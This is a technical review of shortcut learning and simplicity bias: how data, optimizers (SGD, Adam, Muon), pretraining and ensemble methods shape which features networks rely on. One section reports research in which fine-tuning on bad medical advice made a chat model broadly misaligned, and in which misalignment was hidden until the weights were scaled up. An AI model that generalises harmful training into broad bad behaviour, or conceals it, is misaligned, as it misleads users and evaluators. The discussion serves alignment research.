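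Liu and colleagues attribute the speedup to chance patterns in small samples. Fitting these patterns increases the second-layer weights, which increases the gradient that reaches the first layer, where the network learns which bits matter. Training on a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speedup. Changing the initial weights or the learning rate of each layer removed much of the difference between small and large datasets.

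Starting training on a small subset may combine the speed of a small dataset with the coverage of a large one. In *Sometimes less is more*, transformers with a budget of 10,000 updates learned better when they spent the first part of training on a tenth of an 80,000-example dataset. The best of the three schedules tested used the subset for 90% of the updates.

Larger datasets also increased the transformers' advantage on features with errors, if the number of updates grew too. Fully connected networks, by contrast, often memorized the errors. But more data did little to help transformers learn long features.

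The difference persisted when several features competed. One dataset had five features, from a 4-bit feature that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit feature that was always right. Each longer feature was right on every example the shorter ones got right, plus some others, so a network could not gain accuracy by taking a vote among the features. No network came close to 100% test accuracy. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached almost 78%, far above any fully connected network. With larger datasets, the fully connected networks did better, and the transformers never fitted the training set.

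### When the shortcut blocks the core feature

In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments, by contrast, the shortcut delayed learning of the core feature. The two features used separate bits, so learning one didn't help the network learn the other. The delay was small until the shortcut's accuracy passed a threshold, then grew sharply. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Units that have learned the shortcut can also stop responding to the core feature, so a very small network might never learn it.

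LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of their two-bit task shows why the number of exceptions matters so much. Suppose that the network uses only the shortcut, which is wrong on a fraction λ of examples, and gives majority examples a margin of m and minority examples a margin of −m. The push on the shortcut's weight is then proportional to

1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

This reaches zero when m = log((1 − λ)/λ), or about 2.2 if λ is 10% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The shortcut stops growing at that point, but both groups of examples still push the network toward the core feature. In an idealized model of a single unit, the core feature's weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)m. If it starts at 0.01, the time it takes to catch up with the shortcut is:

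| Examples on which the shortcut is wrong | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

The time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. If training stops earlier, the network still relies mainly on the shortcut, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem for full networks.

The factor m in the growth rate comes from the unit's output weight, which grew while the unit learned the shortcut. An unrelated shortcut could therefore speed up learning of the core feature in the same way that chance patterns in a small dataset do. The formula is unreliable when the shortcut is nearly uninformative, because it ignores the output-weight growth that the core feature would cause by itself. Qiu and colleagues saw no such speedup in their experiments, so a shared step better explains the sum-parity results.

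More data and longer training cannot help if the core feature is not the best predictor of the training labels. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which random errors had flipped some bits, with labels taken from the original strings, then tested them on strings without errors. Suppose that the true rule is "1 if all three bits are 1", and that each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. When the input is three ones, the chance that all three were originally ones is 0.7³, or 34%, so the best prediction is 0 for every input. In the compression account, this constant answer takes fewer bits to describe than the true rule and also fewer bits per label, so there is no crossover to the true rule at any dataset size.

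Parity is an exception because the parity of the corrupted bits remains the best guess at the true parity as long as each bit is more likely to be right than wrong. The transformers learned a four-bit parity from corrupted strings, and did so more often than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. On randomly chosen rules, the transformers typically came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted strings but failed to learn the true rule. Success on noisy parity is therefore a poor guide to how transformers handle noisy inputs in general.

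## SGD, Adam and Muon: how the optimizer changes the order of learning

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can rely on different features if they were trained with different optimizers. Gradient descent learns strong features much faster than weak ones. Adam and Muon, the most common optimizers for large models, reduce this difference in speed, which can either weaken or strengthen a network's reliance on a shortcut.

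### What each optimizer does to a gradient

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight whose gradient is 100 times as large as another's moves 100 times as far. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If both gradients stay steady, the two weights move about equally far. Theorists often study *sign descent*, a version of Adam without the averages that uses only the sign of each gradient.

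Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon averages the layer's gradient over recent steps, then sets all the nonzero singular values of this average to about one without changing the directions. *Spectral descent* is a simplified version of Muon that skips the averaging and computes the singular values exactly.

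Unlike Muon's steps, Adam's depend on how the gradient's singular directions line up with individual weights. Suppose a gradient matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so its singular values are 4 and 1. SGD moves four times as far in the first direction as in the second, while sign descent and spectral descent move equally far in both. The matrix with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) has the same singular values, but each of its singular directions mixes the two coordinates. Spectral descent still moves equally far in both directions, but sign descent replaces every entry with 1, so its step is entirely in the stronger direction.

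### One direction at a time or all together

The optimizer's effect on the order of learning is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with spectral descent in a two-layer network of this kind trained with squared error. The result for spectral descent comes from *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025), and it assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and tiny initial weights that already line up with the directions in the data.

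Each direction has a strength s, which is a singular value of the correlation matrix between inputs and targets. Unlike strength in the theory of gradient starvation, this quantity depends on the labels, so it rises with a feature's predictivity as well as its availability. Let a be the amount of a direction that the network has learned, which grows from almost zero to s. Then

gradient descent: a′ = 2a(s − a),

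spectral descent: a = min(t², s).

Under gradient descent, each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so learning starts slowly. If the product of the two weights, a, has a target value s, it grows exponentially at rate 2s and approaches the target in a time roughly proportional to 1/s. Spectral descent increases each weight at a constant unit speed, so a equals t² at time t and reaches s at time √s.

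With strengths of 4 and 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the times to learn each direction almost completely are:

| Method | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Spectral descent | 2 | 1 |

Gradient descent has learned only about 2% of the weaker direction when it has learned 99% of the stronger one. Spectral descent learns both at the same speed and finishes the weaker one first, because there is less of it to learn. The units of time differ between the rows, so the table does not show which method is faster. With L layers, spectral descent takes time proportional to s^(1/L), which brings the finishing times closer together. Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified form of attention, where gradient descent learns one head at a time and spectral descent learns them all together.

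Both methods reach the same solution in the two-layer network. The order of learning can change the outcome only if training stops early or if several solutions fit the data, as they do in most real networks. With the logistic loss, a feature learned first can also leave little gradient for learning the others.

### The case for Adam and Muon

*The Rich and the Simple* argues that Adam resists simplicity bias. Its main theorems concern points in a plane, where one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends. Under gradient descent, every hidden unit comes to point horizontally and the boundary is straight. Under sign descent, the vertical coordinate gets as large an update as the horizontal one, so some units point diagonally and the boundary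 bends.

These theorems assume unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the margin. With ordinary training on the same kind of data, Adam's advantage in accuracy was less than one percentage point. It was much larger on data with a shortcut:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colored corner patch, colors switched in the test | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, shortcut right 95% of the time, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
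| The same networks with a new last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, shortcut right 99% of the time, worst group | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The same networks with a new last layer | 60.4% | 71.4% |

Adam helped the networks encode the core feature but did not stop them from relying on the digit. When the digit predicted the label 99% of the time, they still misclassified almost every image in the worst group. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that Adam made no difference when the simple feature predicted the label perfectly.

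Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA and two language datasets. For the two image datasets, the researchers tried several settings for Adam but took SGD's from earlier work. Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varies greatly with learning rate and weight decay, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

Vasudeva and colleagues tested Muon on a version of Colored MNIST in which color matched the label 99% of the time. Accuracy on the minority groups, where color didn't match the label, rose much earlier with Muon than with normalized versions of gradient descent and sign descent. Color dominates the largest components of the pixel data, while shape appears in smaller ones, so a method that learns all components at the same speed should learn shape sooner.

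Muon also beat SGD on the worst groups of MNIST-CIFAR, CelebA and MultiNLI, but Adam eventually matched Muon on the first two and did better on MultiNLI. Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, had no clear advantage over Adam on Colored MNIST. Equalizing singular values therefore does not seem necessary for this benefit. Upweighting the rare groups helped more than switching to Muon, but it requires group labels.

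### Digits marked with a pixel

In all these tests, the shortcut was easy to learn and probably stronger than the core feature. Dragutinović and colleagues designed a case where the shortcut could be weaker. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images with one bright pixel added to each, at a position that revealed the digit. They then tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

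Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than those trained with Muon. At the end of training, when the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often than the digit. Adam did worse than SGD. Extending training to 100 passes through the data did not change the ranking of SGD and Muon.

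SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse once it was bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Brightening the pixel amplifies it, so this resembles Hermann and colleagues' experiments on availability, but with the optimizer as a second variable.

The comparison across brightness levels used each network's highest accuracy on images without the pixel, taken from any point in training. Someone who had only marked images would not know when to stop training to get that accuracy. The difference at the end of the main run is better evidence because it does not depend on stopping at the right moment.

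This experiment also separates two senses in which a feature can be "simple", having a simple decision boundary and having a strong signal. A linear classifier can read the pixel perfectly, so the pixel is at least as simple as the digit by Shah and colleagues' count of linear pieces. But SGD favored the digit when the pixel was faint, so strength predicts the result better than the shape of the decision boundary. Both features were present in the last hidden layer throughout training, so the optimizers differed in how heavily the networks used each feature, not in whether they learned it.

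### Shared structure and memorized pairs

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether learning everything at once makes a network miss structure that several tasks share. Their routing task has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four vectors, and the network must produce the same four target vectors whatever the source or destination. Each source has its own encoder and each destination has its own decoder, with one hidden layer between them. All the layers are linear.

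The network trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. With SGD, it also gave the right outputs for the 35 combinations it had never seen. With spectral descent, it fitted the 14 training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others. The hidden layer used about four directions with SGD, the minimum needed to represent four numbers, and many more with spectral descent.

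Gradient descent probably favors a shared representation over memorized pairings because many combinations train the shared representation, while only one trains each memorized pairing. These contributions add up, so the shared representation grows faster and comes to dominate. Spectral descent removes the resulting differences in update size, so the shared representation no longer has this early advantage.

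The same researchers found a similar result in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. The model trained with SGD could count in a step size missing from the training data, unlike those trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW. But SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or added the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers contain. The result is therefore weak evidence about language models, which normally use all three. In another test, the AdamW model learned the missing step size when the researchers activated its weights gradually, one head at a time, but success depended heavily on the learning rate.

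### Which feature is strongest

Most of these results can be explained by whether the strongest feature in the data is the core feature or the shortcut. Gradient descent concentrates on the strongest feature. This hurts in Colored MNIST, where color is strongest. It helps when the shortcut is a faint pixel, because the digit is stronger, and in the routing task, because the shared mapping is stronger. With Muon and, less consistently, Adam, the model is more likely to learn weaker features, whether useful or spurious. Choosing the safer optimizer on this basis requires some idea of which shortcuts the data contain and how strong they are.

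For AdamW, strength is not enough. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, instead of adding a penalty to the loss and passing its gradient through Adam's rescaling. Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, added a shortcut to digit images that agreed with the label 95% of the time. He wrote it either on four extra input coordinates, like a colored corner patch, or on 196, like a faint tint. The total strength was the same. He compared networks at equal training loss and measured their accuracy when the shortcut pointed to the wrong class:

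| Training method | Shortcut on 4 coordinates | Shortcut on 196 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with an L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |

An L2 penalty limits the total squared size of the weights, so spreading the shortcut over more coordinates makes no difference to SGD. AdamW's weight decay acts more like a separate limit B on each weight. A hidden unit can then respond to a shortcut spread over k coordinates with strength up to B√k, which is 2B for four coordinates and 14B for 196. Ortega tested this explanation by training with SGD and clipping each weight to a fixed range. Accuracy was 76.4% with the concentrated shortcut and 20.8% with the spread-out one, close to AdamW's results.

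Adam with an L2 penalty had no clear advantage over SGD in Ortega's experiment, even on a task much like the colored-patch test in *The Rich and the Simple*, so Adam's benefit in that paper may depend on training with little or no regularization. The network was small, and AdamW's disadvantage on the spread-out shortcut disappeared when Ortega doubled the shortcut's strength.

### Batch size and larger models

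The theory of spectral descent uses the exact gradient, but large models train on batches, which add noise. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that this noise can restore the order of learning. Suppose that the gradients in two directions are 4 and 1. Without noise, both steps would be 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, it often flips the sign of a gradient, but less often for the larger one. The average steps are then 0.31 and 0.08, which is almost the same ratio as the gradients.

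In their two-layer model with strong noise, spectral descent learns a direction of strength 4 in half the time it takes to learn one of strength 1, a smaller delay than under gradient descent. Small batches don't always have this effect in practice. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64 images in the pixel experiment and 14 examples in the routing task, and Muon or spectral descent still behaved differently from SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues deliberately used large batches, which may have increased the differences they saw.

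Adam has long been the default optimizer for large models. Dragutinović and colleagues report that developers have since used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, and NanoChat, an open-source chatbot project. They also note that SGD is still too unstable to be practical for large-scale training. For large models, the realistic choice is therefore between Adam and Muon, but the clearest results above compare one of them with SGD.

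Jacobs and Burkholz trained a language model with 162 million parameters using Muon and measured its *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions its weight matrices use substantially. Quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. In an image transformer, the effective rank of the matrices that control attention rose by about 42% over the range of batch sizes tested.

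Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on children's stories and found that the models learned rare words faster with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite work by Liu, Wang and Zhang in which GPT-2 models memorized more when trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD. One would expect both results from an optimizer that favors weak features, but neither measures reliance on a shortcut.

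## Language models: easy patterns in pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers with only a few possible labels. In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token from thousands of possibilities, and no single easy pattern predicts them all. There is good evidence that language models learn simple patterns before complex ones, but much less that they learn simple patterns instead of complex ones.

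### Common words first, long dependencies later

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tracked when four language models learned each of 611 words that young children commonly learn. Word frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned the words, but only about 1% of the variation for children.

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared n-gram models with 1,418 snapshots of language models, most of them taken during training. The language models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two other architectures. In all of them, the match with word frequency peaked first, then the match with word pairs, then the match with longer sequences.

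Word frequency, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities when the influence of word frequency peaked. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics implied. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because many five-word sequences are too rare for their counts to be reliable.

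Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short period and leveled off again. They fitted each curve with

loss(t) ≈ b + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ))),

where b is the final loss, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness and τ is the time at its midpoint. On average, τ was earlier for frequent tokens and for tokens that the model could predict from a short context. It kept rising for tokens that needed more than 256 preceding tokens. The model learned general prose earliest and code last.

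Long dependencies in natural text are also rarer, so these measurements can't separate complexity from frequency. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. It still learned the shorter expressions first, so frequency can't be the whole explanation, although the model may also have learned operations from the short expressions that it needed for the long ones.

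### Do early patterns block later ones?

Gradient starvation occurs only when a pattern learned early leaves little loss. Word-pair statistics fail to predict much of a text, so many tokens still provide a gradient for learning longer dependencies. Word pairs therefore resemble a shortcut with many exceptions, which usually delays learning of the core feature without preventing it permanently.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, argue that some early errors persist. They trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on pairs of sentences from 67 grammatical categories. The model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. In 34 categories, its preference was right both early and late in training. In nine, its preference was wrong early but right later. In the other 24, its average preference was wrong in both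 periods, although in one of these it was right by the end of training.

They suggest that the model made errors because it relied on how often pairs of adjacent words occur. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that uses only adjacent words scores the wrong sentence higher. Manna and colleagues considered 14 of the 24 categories suitable for testing this explanation, and it fitted 12 of them.

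This is weak evidence that the model was stuck. The researchers judged the fit by inspecting the sentences when they already knew which categories the model got wrong. They had not yet run a word-pair model. Their language model was also less accurate on these tests than a published 5-gram model, so it may simply have needed more training.

However, scale does not always remove the problem. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models trained on more data still predicted familiar word sequences that did not fit the context. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Qin and colleagues in which the syntactic complexity of the training data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

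### Upsampling the examples that a small model learns late

Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, tried to reduce simplicity bias by changing the training data. They started from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that computes each gradient after moving the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. SAM tends to find solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, but it takes a lot of computation for language models.

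Their theory covers a simplified transformer that sees several input-output pairs from a linear rule and must predict the output for a new input. A feature is a direction in which the inputs vary, and its strength λ is the variance in that direction. The attention heads learn one feature at a time, strongest first. Early in learning, the weight v on a feature changes at the rate

gradient descent: v′ = λ²v²,

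SAM: v′ = λ²v² − κλ²v,

where κ is proportional to the size of SAM's perturbation. SAM slows the learning of every feature, but Gangavarapu and colleagues proved that it makes the learning times more even relative to one another.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but the effect can be very small. Suppose that every weight starts at 0.01 and that early learning ends at 0.1·λ^(−1/3), the form the theorem assumes. With κ = 0.005, half the largest value allowed, the times are:

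| Method | Strength 2 | Strength 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 21.9 | 90.0 | 4.12 |
| SAM | 31.4 | 128.4 | 4.09 |

In this model, SAM cannot bring the ratio below 4, which is the square of the ratio of strengths. In simulations, both SAM and gradient descent on upsampled data also led to more even learning and lower test loss, but the theorem covers only SAM.

The language-model experiments used MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 math questions with answers. The researchers trained a proxy model with 70 million parameters for a third of a pass through the data and recorded its loss on every example at five points. Clustering these loss curves into two groups put about 38% of the examples in the group with the higher loss. The researchers upsampled this group and fine-tuned four larger models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on the new mixture.

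Average accuracy on six sets of math problems rose for every model, with both the AdamW and Muon optimizers. The largest relative gain was 18%, which would take a model from 30% accuracy to about 35%. The weaker models gained most. The researchers used accuracy on the same test problems to choose which checkpoint to report, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

The controls rule out extra training as the cause. Upsampling the same number of random examples made little difference, and upsampling easy ones lowered accuracy. Using the 2.7-billion-parameter target model as its own proxy worked about as well as using the small proxy. Having a language model rephrase the hard examples helped less than duplicating them, perhaps because only about half of the rephrased versions still counted as hard. Combining rephrasing with duplication worked best.

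These results show that upsampling examples a small model learns late helps, but not that it helps by reducing simplicity bias. Gangavarapu and colleagues assume that a low loss means the model has found an easy feature, and that high-loss examples contain only complex ones. But an example can also have a high loss because its format is rare or its mathematics is difficult. Upsampling such examples may help by bringing the training mixture closer to the test problems, as ordinary data selection would. Testing the model on problems where an easy cue points to the wrong answer would distinguish these explanations. Researchers can run this kind of test on Just Train Twice, which similarly upweights a first model's errors, by measuring its effect on groups where the shortcut fails.

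Learning times can be useful for selecting data, even without invoking simplicity bias. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to examples whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen period of training, and validation loss fell 11% faster.

### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples from one domain can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why the model doesn't learn only the narrow task. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

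Adding good advice from other domains to the training data did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Cutting that share to a twelfth reduced general misalignment to zero, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Penalizing changes outside medicine did work. During training, the researchers minimized both the usual loss on the bad medical advice and the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs on other topics. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty could merely hide the general solution. The model then appeared misaligned only on medical questions, but became generally misaligned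 when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights.

They made three pairs of narrow and general solutions, each of which changed one layer of a 48-layer model. One pair used a single vector added to the layer's activations, and the other two used small trainable matrices called LoRA adapters. They then compared the solutions in three ways:

- **Loss for a given norm.** They multiplied the fine-tuned weights by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data each time. At its best norm, the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one at its own best norm, and it typically needed a smaller norm to get there.
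- **Stability under noise.** They replaced the weights x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. As ε increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
- **Stability under further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

One reader of the post objected that we should expect a model trained with an extra penalty to fit the training data less well. This weakens the first comparison, because a different method might find a better narrow solution. The third comparison is stronger, because ordinary training started from the narrow solution and still moved the model away from it.

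Another explanation from the discussion is that the narrow rule requires the model to classify each question as medical or not. If it assigns only a 95% probability that a question about jaw pain belongs in the bad-advice domain, it must leave some probability for good advice, which raises its loss. A model that always gives bad advice avoids this extra loss. The researchers had not tested this explanation.

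In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, to look for better-aligned solutions. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another with similar or higher training loss. In most of their experiments with different models and datasets, broad misalignment increased as training loss fell. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, but changing the schedule explores only a small part of the possible solutions.

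Superficial features of the data can also affect the details of such experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. Differences in response length largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior.

### Is this the same kind of "easy"?

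Comparing solutions by norm is close to margin maximization, which also favors small weights. But Turner and colleagues measured the size of a *change* to a pretrained model. The general solution may need only a small change because pretraining has produced a broad representation of bad behavior. The solution would then be easy because it is more available, much as pretraining on ImageNet made animals more available than color in the dog and cat experiment. The measurement does not show that the general solution would be simpler for a network with random weights.

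The medical training data also resemble a dataset with a perfect shortcut, because they contain no examples on which the narrow and general rules disagree. Good advice from other domains provides such examples, but the model still learned the general solution when they made up five-sixths of the data. This is possibly because the original model already gave good advice, so these examples produced little gradient until its behavior had begun to change.

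Stability under noise is a separate property, similar to what SAM favors. Here the general solution was the more stable one, so SAM might favor broad misalignment even if it reduces simplicity bias in Gangavarapu and colleagues' model.

### Newer uses of "gradient starvation"

In the original theory of gradient starvation, one feature already classifies an example correctly, which weakens the gradient for learning another. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a different problem in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common training method, a language model writes a group of answers to each question. With pass-or-fail scoring, each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward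 equals the average and the group contributes no gradient.

If each answer is right with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Chance that an answer is right | Groups of 4 with no gradient | Groups of 8 with no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% |

In one run on grade-school math problems, 69% of the groups of four answers gave no gradient. The base model was right about a quarter of the time, but its success rate varied greatly between questions, which made groups of all right or all wrong answers more common than if every question had been equally hard.

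Nie and colleagues' remedy is to score right answers +1 and wrong answers −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. With groups of four, this raised accuracy from 25.5% before training to 73.8%, while the standard method reached 28.4%. With groups of eight, the fixed scores reached 85.8% and the standard method reached 81.7%.

This mostly differs from the original mechanism. About four-fifths of the groups without a gradient were entirely *wrong*, whereas in ordinary classification wrong answers produce the largest gradients. The subtraction removes the signal, and no second feature is involved. Groups that are entirely right are closer to the original mechanism, because if the model reached its answers through a shortcut, they would provide no gradient toward a better method.

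Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, use the term "gradient starvation" for fine-tuning in which common, easy tokens crowd out rare ones that matter more for reasoning. They cite Pezeshki and colleagues, but their position paper does not measure the effect. Their argument is mainly about how common the easy tokens are. But easy tokens lose influence as the model learns them, because the gradient on a token's output score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives that token. If easy tokens are 100 times as common as hard ones, and the model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, the two kinds contribute about equally to the gradient. If the model improves further on the easy tokens, most of the gradient comes from the hard ones.

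The original mechanism would apply if an easy cue and a harder one both predicted the *same* token. Gangavarapu and colleagues describe this possibility without using the term. They say that once a model recognizes a familiar phrase, the loss falls even if the model has not learned the reasoning that leads to the same words. They infer this from the loss and do not alter the phrase to test whether the model depends on it.

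## Training several models that must rely on different features

When an easy feature already fits the training data, a network gets little gradient for learning a second one. One remedy is to train several models and penalize them for relying on the same feature. Different random starting weights alone are not enough to make the models rely on different features.

Ordinary ensembles, whose members train independently, failed in Shah and colleagues' noisier slab experiment because every member made the same mistakes. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy, the highest possible from the linear feature alone. On data with only five-slab features, single networks also reached about 75%, but because they had too few training examples. In that case, networks with different starting weights relied on different slab features, and averaging five networks improved accuracy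 by about 15%, while averaging ten improved it by about 20%. Ordinary ensembles can therefore combine equally simple features, but they don't learn to use features harder than the simplest one.

### Penalizing aligned gradients

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* adds a penalty that pushes the models apart during training. The *input gradient* of a model shows which changes to the input would alter its output most, so it indicates which features the model uses. Let h be an input, or the features that a shared network extracts from it, and let gᵢ(h) be the score that model i gives to its preferred class. The similarity of models i and j at h is

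δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

Training then minimizes

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ δᵢⱼ(hₖ),

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss of model i, λ is the strength of the penalty and k runs over the training examples. The first term makes all the models agree at the training points. The second gives them different slopes there, so their predictions diverge on inputs that differ from the training data.

Suppose two linear models are trained on data in which two features both equal the label. If both models have weights (1, 1), their similarity is 2. If one has weights (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), they fit the data just as well, but their similarity is zero.

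The researchers tested the penalty on the four-tile collages described earlier, where ordinary training and spectral decoupling had produced only models that used the handwritten digit. With the new penalty, every collection of 32 models included some that used each of the other tiles. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each tile when the other three were random:

| Models trained together | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
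|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 32 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| 96 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this tile informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Each model was typically good at one tile. This is strong evidence that the penalty changes which features networks learn, but the penalty is an inefficient way to find the hardest features. Even 96 models did not match a network trained on data where only the photograph was informative.

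A low penalty also does not guarantee that the models use different features. If the inputs have a third coordinate that is always zero in training, models with weights (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −3) have a similarity of −5, lower than in the example above, although both rely on the same feature. The same problem can arise with real inputs, which contain many directions in which the training data barely vary.

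The gains on photographs were smaller. On the test with people doing things in unusual places, the penalty improved the best of 64 models from 64.9% to 67.1% and the average model from 62.0% to 64.4%, so the gap between them did not widen. The penalty may have helped there by regularizing every model rather than by making the collection more varied. Spectral decoupling, which has no term for diversity, did almost as well, with a best model at 67.0%.

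### Disagreement on unlabeled data

Two methods from 2022 compare the models' predictions on unlabeled examples in which the features occur in new combinations. They do this instead of using gradients at the training points, which give only indirect information about how the models will differ elsewhere.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, or "heads", usually two. All the heads learn to predict the training labels. At the same time, a penalty on the unlabeled data pushes each pair of heads toward statistical independence. The penalty is their *mutual information*,

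Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))],

where p(a, b) is how often one head predicts a while the other predicts b. It is zero if one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite always disagree but use the same feature. A head could also become independent by giving every unlabeled example the same label, so another term keeps each head's predictions close to an expected mix of classes. After training, someone labels a few examples, and the head with the highest accuracy on them becomes the final model.

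Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained separate models one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first model trains in the ordinary way. The second fits the same labels but also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabeled example:

−log(p₁·(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)·p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to one of the two classes. Any later model must disagree with all the earlier ones. Training the models at the same time proved unstable.

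Suppose that every waterbird in the training set has water behind it and every landbird has land, and that the first model has learned to classify by background. The unlabeled set contains gulls in forests and sparrows over lakes. For a gull in a forest, the first model assigns 99% probability to "landbird". If the second model also uses the background, with the same confidence, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0198, and the penalty is 3.92. If it uses the bird instead, with the same confidence, the sum is 0.9802 and the penalty is 0.02. Both versions of the second model fit the training labels equally well, so the penalty favors the one that uses the bird.

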